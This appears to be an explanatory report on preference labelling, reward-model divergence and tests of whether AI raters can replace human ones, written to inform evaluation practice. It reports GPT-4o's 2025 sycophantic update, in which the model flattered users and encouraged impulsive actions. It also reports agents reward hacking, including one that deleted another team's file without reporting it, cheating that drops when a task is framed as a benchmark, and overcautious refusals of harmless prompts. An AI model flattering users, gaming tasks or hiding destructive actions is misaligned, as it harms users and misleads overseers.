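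Some entries are also based on little data. The confidence interval for Llama 3.3's average accuracy runs from 1.01 to 2.32, even though the scale ends at 2.

Across all 12 models, preference and safety are almost unrelated. The rank correlation between preference score and failures is about −0.06 for harmlessness and −0.08 for accuracy. A strongly negative value would mean that clinicians preferred the models that failed less often. The paper's chart gives −0.64 for harmlessness, but the data in the table do not reproduce that value. Its meaning also depends on whether the researchers used the preference score or the ranking position, where 1 is best, because the two would give correlations with opposite signs. The result is also fragile with so few models. Leaving out GPT-OSS alone moves the harmlessness correlation from −0.06 to −0.38.

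The paper's text also describes some of the most preferred models as having negative average scores, but the only negative average in the table is Qwen-VL Max's for accuracy, and that model came ninth.

### Differences between specialties

Failure rates varied far more between specialties than between models. In the study, an answer counts as dangerous if it fails on either harmlessness or accuracy.

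| Specialty | Dangerous | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

If an evaluator pooled the ECG and reproductive health answers, the combined rate would be about 36%, which describes neither specialty.

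The word "dangerous" overstates the ECG result. Of all the ECG answers, 65.5% failed only on accuracy, so clinicians considered most of the wrong readings inaccurate without rating them harmful. The paper also gives ECG failure rates of 35% to 53% for the five models that read images, and it does not explain why these are so much lower than the table's 89.9%. Surgery had the lowest failure rate in the table, with no failures in 41 answers, but the true rate could still be about 7%.

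Specialties also differ in how difficult their questions are. For example, the median prompt length was 15 words in endocrinology and 92 in intensive care. Across the dataset, the harmlessness failure rate was 22.0% on shorter prompts and 36.9% on longer ones, while the models refused about 1.5% of both. The researchers therefore warn against reading the table as a list of inherently dangerous specialties.

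They also test a way to correct the labels by reversing a clinician's preference when the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. Several models change places when the ranking is recalculated. A developer could correct training labels in the same way if raters score safety separately. But judging by the contradiction rates, this would change at most about 6% of the labels, and it wouldn't help when both answers have the same safety scores.

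Most of these models now have newer versions, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The scores are also clinicians' opinions of written answers and do not measure patient outcomes.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the training of a widely used model, and the company's usual tests missed a harmful change in the model's behaviour, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

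OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of good advice. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern because of its possible effects on mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

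The update included several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

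A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and user ratings score it two points above. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and user ratings have a weight of $\lambda$, the flattering answer's total advantage is

$$2\lambda - 1$$

Training favours the candid answer when $\lambda$ is below one half and the flattering answer when it is above, even though neither signal changes. OpenAI's account does not include the actual weights or scores.

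Before the release, the results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on stored sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The measures in these A/B tests include thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well on them, so the A/B tests could not independently check the new training signal.

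Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. When the testers' impressions conflicted with the positive metrics, OpenAI relied on the metrics.

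By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In this case, OpenAI added a signal alongside other changes rather than replacing one signal with another, and it has not shown how much each contributed. The A/B results also favoured the new model instead of showing a tie. This is hardly reassuring for a developer who relies on preference tests, since even a positive result failed to rule out behaviour that the company then had to withdraw.

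Prolific's data suggest that the underlying preference for flattery can be small. AI judges scored how sycophantic each model was in the conversations behind 49,383 votes. An increase of one standard deviation in relative sycophancy multiplied a model's odds of winning by 1.33, but about 60% of that effect reflected differences between models. After Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, the multiplier was 1.12, compared with 1.28 for doing more to achieve the user's goal. If two answers are otherwise equally good, odds of 1.12 to 1 mean that the more flattering one wins 52.8% of the time. An evaluator would need about 2,450 comparisons to detect that preference reliably.

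In response, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

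### Current models on a test of cheating

Independent testers now also measure such behaviour directly. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures sycophancy, and another measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which is known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

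Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios several times and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. Three of the models tested lead general capability rankings, and their rates differ by up to a factor of ten:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |

This test compares whole models, and the three companies use different data, training methods and safeguards, any of which could explain the gaps. To isolate the effect of a training signal, a developer would have to train the same starting model twice, changing only the signal, and run both versions through a similar test.

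The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same average as Fable 5.2, and Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. A model that does well on one hazard also may not do well on others. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

The tie between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 did not extend to another set of tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative analysis on the forum LessWrong, reported cheating rates of about 30% for Opus 5.5 and 10% for Fable 5.2. Most of Fable's cheating occurred in two of the test environments, and its rate in almost all the others was close to zero. On a separate task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut, Fable cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying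 the task as part of a benchmark.

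## How training widens small differences between two signals

The cheating rates above describe finished models whose developers made many different choices. Suppose instead that a developer changes only the training signal, and that the old and new signals agree on nearly every answer in a test set. Policies trained on the two signals can still behave differently, because training pushes a policy towards high-scoring answers, including ones the starting model rarely wrote. Few labels cover those rare answers, so their scores depend largely on how the reward model generalises from labels on other answers.

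### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection is a simple example of this effect. It draws $n$ answers from the starting model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The returned answers shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, as they do in training, even though the language model does not change.

Suppose reward models A and B give identical scores, between 0 and 1, to 99% of the answers that a language model writes to a medical question. The other 1% state a precise dose without a source. A scores these answers 2 and B scores them −1. Given two random answers, A and B disagree about which is better only if exactly one of them contains an unsourced dose. The chance of that is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2%, so they would agree on about 98% of random pairs.

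With best-of-n, A returns an unsourced dose if at least one of the $n$ answers contains one. B returns one only if all of them do. The chance that A and B return different answers is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^n - 0.01^n$$

| Answers drawn ($n$) | Chance that A and B return different answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 47.4% |
| 256 | 92.4% |

The starting model gave an unsourced dose 1% of the time. With 64 answers to choose from, A returns an unsourced dose 47% of the time and B almost never does.

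Disagreement at the same rate can also be harmless. Suppose A and B agree on everything except the order of the worst 14% of answers, which B ranks in reverse. They again disagree on about 2% of random pairs, since $0.14^2 \approx 0.02$. But they return different answers only if all $n$ come from the worst 14%, and with four answers the chance of that is 0.04%. The agreement rate is 98% in both examples, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the signals disagree about the highest-scoring answers, where disagreement matters.

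### From selection to training

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The training objective given earlier, which subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a known best solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score is divided by the penalty's weight $\tau$ and then exponentiated, so a small difference in scores can become a large difference in probabilities.

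Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer 0.1% of the time. One reward model scores this answer the same as every other answer, and a second scores it one point higher. The policy trained on the first reward model still gives the answer 0.1% of the time. The optimal policy for the second gives it 0.27% of the time if $\tau$ is 1, 13% if $\tau$ is 0.2 and 96% if $\tau$ is 0.1. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it moves the policy in the same direction.

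An answer this rare would appear in about one labelled pair in 500. If the reward model is trained only on the raters' labels, little in the data determines whether the answer gets the extra point.

### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how far reward models trained on the same labels can diverge. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, they then trained each copy five times on the same preference labels, using a different seed each time. This produced 25 reward models of each size per task.

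At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the reward models predicted held-out labels with a mean accuracy of 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on dialogue. The standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points, so the 25 models were practically the same by this usual test.

Best-of-n selection gave a different result. The table shows the share of prompts on which two of these reward models chose the same answer, for pairs that shared a pretraining seed and pairs that did not.

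| Answers drawn ($n$) | Summaries, different seeds | Summaries, same seed | Dialogue, different seeds | Dialogue, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.1% | 85.9% | 81.2% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 61.8% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 40.0% | 56.7% | 43.6% | 54.7% |
| 32 | 32.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% | 46.6% |
| 64 | 26.2% | 43.3% | – | – |

Agreement falls partly because there are more answers to choose from. Two random choices from 64 would match only 1.6% of the time. A different choice may also be just as good, since 64 summaries of one post probably include several good ones.

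When a reward model picked the summary it scored highest out of 64, it scored that summary 2.21 points above the average. Reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same summary 1.68 points above average, about three quarters of the apparent improvement. The proportion was about the same when the model picked from two summaries, but the gap between the scores grew from 0.15 points with two summaries to 0.53 with 64.

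Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning. On summarization, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers diverged as training went on, especially when the penalty for drift was weak. The policy was adapting to the particular reward model used to train it.

Too weak a penalty could make the policy worse, as scored by a separate, much larger reward model. On dialogue with the smallest reward models, lowering the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.1 raised this score from 0.64 to 1.43, but lowering it to 0.025 reduced the score to −0.35. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the score at a weight of 0.025 was still 2.32.

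The policies also formatted their answers differently. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list, so the labels gave little reason to expect a policy to favour lists. But when the researchers trained policies on five medium-sized reward models with different pretraining seeds, three of the policies came to use lists in about half their answers.

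With 64 candidate summaries, averaging the scores of five reward models with different pretraining seeds raised the win rate over the starting model to 90.0%, from 85.3% with a single reward model. The larger reward model judged these comparisons. But a policy trained on such an average also used lists in about half its dialogue answers. When reward models all generalise in the same wrong way, their agreement is poor evidence that a high score is deserved.

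The researchers call reward models like these underspecified, meaning that the training data determine their behaviour only on similar data. T5 is small and old by current standards, but newer reward models vary too. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. The ten models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

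Raw scores can exaggerate the disagreement, however, because only the gaps between scores for the same prompt matter. Adding five points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change how they rank. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by training their reward models to keep the scores in each pair centred near zero.

In both studies, the reward models diverged even though the labels were the same. A developer who changes raters adds a difference in labels to this variation. To attribute a change in behaviour to the new raters, the developer therefore needs to know how much two policies differ when both learn from the old raters' labels.

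### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

A high score on held-out labels is still worth having. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how much it reveals about the policy. They made ten versions of a reward model by randomly reversing different shares of the training labels. Each version took a turn as the true standard, and the researchers measured how well policies optimised for the other nine did by that standard:

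$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

$J^*$ is a policy's average score under the true standard, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy optimised for the other reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised for the true standard. The ratio is 1 if $\pi$ scores as well as $\pi^*$, and negative if $\pi$ scores worse than $\pi_0$.

The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different policies. The PPO runs had no penalty for drift, so training was less restrained than usual. Random reversals also imitate noisy raters, whereas human and AI raters differ partly in bias.

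Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of prompt did not reliably solve the problem. On mathematics prompts, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the policy's mathematics results under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO. For safety prompts, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.53. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO. If so, training on two signals that agree on every medical prompt could still produce different medical answers, because the signals disagree on other prompts.

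*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, found a similar contrast between selection and training. In most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of choosing the best of 16 answers.

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the policy they were training. Others produced poor policies despite high benchmark scores. These came from a different model family than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO.

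The first result is good news for developers who replace a signal, because two reward models can differ a lot in accuracy and still produce policies of about the same quality. The Google comparison of RLAIF and RLHF also found this. But Malik and colleagues measured quality as an average over nine tasks, so we can't tell from their result whether the policies had the same rare failures.

### The same rankings with different gaps

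Accuracy counts how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly and ignores the gap between their scores. In reinforcement learning, the gap determines how strongly the policy moves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread of scores by their variance over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

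If this variance is close to zero, the policy's likely answers all score about the same, so training does little to favour one over another. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance averaged over the training prompts. If the average variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies however accurate the reward model is.

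They tested this by taking the reward model that defined the true score and compressing its scores without changing their order. The resulting model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. They compared it with conventionally trained reward models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Over six passes through the training prompts, the perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy's true score much more slowly than the less accurate ones. Longer training can reverse this advantage, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model eventually stops improving and may get worse.

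Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

Switching between human and AI raters can change the spread of scores because human labels tend to be noisier. Suppose one kind of rater prefers the safer of two answers 99% of the time and the other does so 60% of the time. The majority choice is the same for both, but under the Bradley-Terry model the score gap between the answers is 4.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. With the same penalty and amount of training, the first signal would move the policy much more strongly towards the safer answer.

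This could matter most for rare prompts. According to Razin and colleagues, a prompt barely affects the direction of training if its likely answers all score about the same. If one signal separates safe and unsafe answers in an emergency and the other barely does, the behaviour of a policy trained on the second signal will depend mostly on its starting point and on what it learns from other prompts.

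### Rare answers with very large errors

The penalty for drift should limit all these effects by keeping the policy close to the starting model, whose answers the raters have seen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when it can do so. They write the reward as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how quickly very large values become rare among the starting model's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

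$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

This means that large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the limit fails for some $s$, the distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose a policy copies the starting model except that it gives answers with a reward above some threshold $t$ more often, with a total probability of $10/t$. These answers contribute at least 10 points to the average reward, whatever the threshold. How far the policy drifts from the starting model depends on how rare these answers were to begin with. The table compares a heavy tail, $P(U > t) = t^{-3}$, with a light one, $P(U > t) = e^{-t}$.

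| Threshold $t$ | How often the policy gives such answers | Drift with a heavy tail | Drift with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise its average reward by 10 points while the drift shrinks towards zero. If the huge rewards come from errors, the answers are no better than before. With the light tail, the same gain always requires about 10 units of drift, so the penalty discourages it.

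Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small drift. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. But if the value and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the best policy's true value without bound.

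The heavy-tailed case is especially hard to detect. In the second row of the table, the policy gives a bad answer once in 100,000 answers. Its win rate would be unchanged, and a test with a few thousand answers would probably miss them. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also earn high rewards, and that the course of training determines which one appears.

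The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while drifting by 13.35 units.

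This is reassuring about the extreme case, but the researchers could measure only the total reward, not the error in it. They also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. For example, if a reward model makes its largest errors on mediocre answers, the highest scores may go mostly to those answers, even with light tails. Such dependence could explain why policies can get worse under a weak penalty, as they did with the smallest reward models in the T5 experiments.

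### Experiments that change only the labels

A brief search found no 2026 experiment that trained the same model once on human labels and once on AI labels and compared the two policies slice by slice. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) covers a related problem. It treats human and AI labels as coming from two different sets of preference probabilities and corrects for the AI judge's bias during training. This worked better than mixing the two kinds of label, but the method is designed to improve the policy, not to test whether the raters are interchangeable.

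The closest experiment compares two kinds of AI label. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained one model on the same 465 pairs of answers with labels from two sources. For the first source, the language model Llama 3.3 read only each prompt and recorded facts about it, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Fixed rules then combined these with facts about the answers to produce a preference. The second source used facts about the prompt that Llama 3.3 recorded while also reading an answer.

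Averaged over five training runs, the policy trained on the first source refused 85.0% of toxic prompts, and the researchers could not detect a difference from the other policy. On harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, the first policy refused 40.8%, 3.0 percentage points less than the other. A developer who tested only toxic prompts would have missed this difference in how often the policies refused harmless requests.

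Lyu and Rahmani describe the comparison as exploratory. Both sets of labels came from the same language model, so the result provides little evidence of how much human and AI labels would differ.

A very close match between human and AI labels on the starting model's answers cannot establish on its own that the two signals are interchangeable. Suppose two raters agree on all of 1,000 random pairs. With 95% confidence, they could still disagree on up to 0.3% of such pairs. In the example of the unsourced doses, that corresponds to 0.15% of answers, and with 64 answers to choose from, A would return an answer with an unsourced dose about 9% of the time. A developer therefore also has to train a policy on each signal, compare how the policies behave, and collect both raters' labels on the answers that the trained policies give.

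## Testing whether two sets of raters can be told apart

A developer with human and AI labels for the same items can measure how often the AI agrees with a human. Humans also disagree with one another, so there is no natural agreement rate that the AI should have to reach. Researchers have therefore built tests that use human disagreement as the benchmark. The most lenient test requires an AI rater to match a group of people about as well as another person would. The most demanding trains a classifier to guess whether a label came from a person or an AI.

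### Leaving out one human at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out a procedure for researchers who want to replace human labels ("annotator" is another word for rater). It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one human, rater $j$, and compare how well $j$ and the AI each match the humans who remain. For a choice between categories, the match $S_i$ on item $i$ is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label. They then compute two shares over the $n$ items that $j$ labelled:

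$$\rho_j^{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{S_i(\mathrm{AI}) \ge S_i(j)\}, \qquad \rho_j^{\mathrm{H}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{S_i(j) \ge S_i(\mathrm{AI})\}$$

Ties count in both shares and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the share of items on which the human was the better match, minus the share on which the AI was. The AI beats rater $j$ if a t-test shows that

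$$\rho_j^{\mathrm{H}} - \rho_j^{\mathrm{AI}} < \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the money and effort saved by using AI labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison for every human and correct for the number of tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the humans.

An allowance of 0.2 is generous. Suppose three experts agree with each other on all of 100 pairs. The AI agrees with them on 90 pairs and picks the wrong response on the other ten, which all concern medication. Each expert matches the other two better than the AI does on those ten pairs and ties with the AI on the rest, so the difference is 0.1. That is significantly below 0.2, so the test counts the AI as beating all three experts. The allowance is also largest for experts, whose labels developers are most likely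 to want in high-stakes fields. The researchers suggest that such fields could require the AI to beat more than half of the raters, but this AI would pass even if it had to beat all of them.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of them with a plain prompt, and on a ninth when the prompt included four labelled examples. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations and say which is better, the task closest to preference labelling. GPT-4o gave the experts' majority label 68% of the time on MT-Bench but beat none of the experts. MT-Bench has only about two experts per item, so limited data may partly explain the failure.

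An overall pass could also hide failures on particular questions. In one dataset, raters scored skin lesions on five features that help identify melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six human raters on the pooled scores. When the researchers tested each feature separately, the models did well on colour but poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that an AI that always gave the majority label would match the other raters at least as well as any human does on every item. It would still be easy to tell apart from the humans, because no individual human sides with the majority that consistently. Their test therefore measures whether an AI is a good enough substitute for a human rater, not whether it judges as people do.

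### Swapping the AI into a human panel

The Statistical Turing Test comes closer to a test of sameness. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, start with a panel of humans and measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, written here as $R$:

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much the raters disagree, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers replace one human with the AI, recompute $R$, put the human back and repeat with the next. They do this on many random resamples of the items. The AI passes if an equivalence test shows that its average effect on agreement lies within a margin in both directions:

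$$|R_{\text{mixed}} - R_{\text{human}}| < (R_a - R_b) \times \text{fraction}$$

$R_a$ and $R_b$ are the agreement scores of two separate groups of humans who labelled the same items, so the margin depends on how much human groups differ. The fraction, for example 0.5, sets how strict the test is.

He and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4o mini on two tasks with 100 items each. One was rating films from 1 to 5, and the other was judging whether political statements about COVID-19 were true.

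| | Film ratings | Political fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters on the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Agreement, humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Agreement with the AI swapped in | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Agreement with random labels swapped in | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the AI | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result for the AI | Passed | Failed |

The AI failed the test on fact-checking, even though it changed agreement by only 0.002, because the margin was uncertain. Over ten repetitions, the margin had a standard deviation of 0.030, almost as large as the margin itself, so it was probably close to zero in some runs. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the AI differed from the humans.

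More convincing evidence from the same experiment is that GPT-4o mini tended to choose the middle category rather than "true" or "false", while people used the ends of the scale more. The agreement score barely reflected this tendency, so two raters can have the same effect on a panel's agreement and still label differently.

Large panels make the test less sensitive. He et al. show that the effect of replacing one rater shrinks in proportion to the number of raters. With 43 people on the panel, even random labels lowered agreement by only 0.008. The p-values also need caution, because the formula seems to count each resample as a new observation. If so, a researcher could lower the p-value by drawing more resamples, without collecting another label. On film ratings, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of resamples grew.

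### Panels without fixed members

Both tests need the same people to label many of the same items. Preference datasets rarely work that way, because large pools of people each contribute a few judgements and many datasets leave out who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Their AltRA-Test ignores raters' identities and uses only the set of labels on each item:

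1. Resample the items at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw $k$ human labels for each item, usually three, and compute their agreement $R_h$.
3. Replace one of the labels on each item with the AI's label and compute the new agreement $R_m$.
4. Record the change in agreement plus a margin, $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$, and repeat several hundred times.

The AI passes if the recorded value is above zero in at least about 95% of the resamples. This is a non-inferiority test, so an AI that raises agreement passes too. With three labels per item, the margin is

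$$\varepsilon = c\,(1 - R_h), \qquad c = 0.1$$

This allows the AI to increase disagreement by up to a tenth. Human agreement may therefore fall by 0.01 from 0.9, but by 0.08 from 0.2, which is a 40% drop.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings when they reasoned before answering, and in 95 with each judge's best prompting method. The second figure is slightly inflated because each judge had up to five attempts on the same items.

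Results depended mostly on the task, so a developer can't assume that a judge that passes on one task will pass on another. Every judge passed when inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating hate speech, loneliness or the persuasiveness of arguments. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between AI responses, swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12.

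One image dataset has known correct answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations with four possible labels, 88% of AI raters that were more accurate than the humans passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. With only two labels, as in a simple preference vote, 82% passed with 200 items.

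The three tests can give quite different verdicts on the same labels. Omar and colleagues ran all of them on DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 conversations with a chatbot. Eleven AI judges took part, each with its best prompt:

| Test | What an AI judge has to show | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | It matches the other raters about as well as a left-out human, for at least half of the humans | 9 of 11 |
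| AltRA-Test | It does not lower agreement by more than the margin | 4 of 11 |
| Statistical Turing Test | It neither lowers nor raises agreement by more than the margin | 2 of 11 |

Nobody knows the correct answers for these conversations, so the experiment can't show which test was right. But a developer who tried all three tests and reported the most favourable could present most of the judges as adequate, so developers have to choose the test and margin before they see the results.

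### When raters give measurements

A preference vote has no size, so these tests treat every disagreement about a vote alike. Medical imaging has a related method for raters who give measurements. Tromp, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, used it to evaluate software that measures the heart on ultrasound scans. The individual equivalence coefficient (IEC) is

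$$\mathrm{IEC} = \frac{Q_{TR} - Q_{RR}}{Q_{RR}/2}$$

$Q_{TR}$ is the average squared difference between the software and a human reader, and $Q_{RR}$ is the average squared difference between two human readers. If $Q_{TR}$ is 225 and $Q_{RR}$ is 200, the IEC is (225 − 200)/(200/2), or 0.25. If readers' errors are independent, half of $Q_{RR}$ is the variance of one reader's errors, so an IEC of 0.25 means that the variance of the software's errors is 25% larger than a human's. An IEC of zero means the software is as close to the human readers as they are to each other, and a negative IEC means it is closer.

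Tromp and colleagues used 602 heart scans from 600 people, with three human readings of each, and set the margin at 0.25 in advance. The software passed for all 23 measurements, with upper confidence limits ranging from −0.71 for the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat to 0.20 for one measure of how fast the heart muscle moves.

However, the software gave no result when an image or measurement failed its quality checks, so the hardest scans were more likely to be left out of the comparison. It produced a value for 88% of the readable scans on average, and the lowest figure for any measurement was 69%. Each reader also chose which video and heartbeat to measure, which may have added to the differences between readers.

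Squaring gives large errors more weight, but a large error can still have little effect on the IEC if it is rare. If software is as accurate as a human reader on 999 patients in 1,000 but off by $D$ times a reader's typical error on the other one, its IEC is about $0.001 \times D^2$, which stays below 0.25 until $D$ reaches nearly 16.

The formula also works for votes if a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0. In the Google experiment, PaLM 2 agreed with humans on summaries slightly more often than humans agreed with one another. Its IEC was therefore between about −0.37 and −0.09. This rough calculation has no confidence interval, but it suggests PaLM 2 would have looked like an adequate replacement for a human rater on that task.

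### Guessing who gave the label

All the methods so far reduce the raters' labels to a measure of agreement. A classifier can look for any pattern that separates the two groups. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained classifiers on judgements from humans and from 20 AI models. The classifier sees the scores and features of the rated text, such as its length, vocabulary and sentence structure, together with another AI model's own ratings of the text. It never sees a written explanation. For each judgement $i$ it produces a number $z_i$ that is higher the more the judgement looks like an AI's. For a group of $k$ judgements from the same source, it adds them up:

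$$\text{score}(G) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

If the total exceeds a threshold, the classifier labels the group as AI. Li and colleagues report success as F1, which combines the share of AI judgements the classifier detects with the share of its AI labels that are correct. Random guessing scores about 50%.

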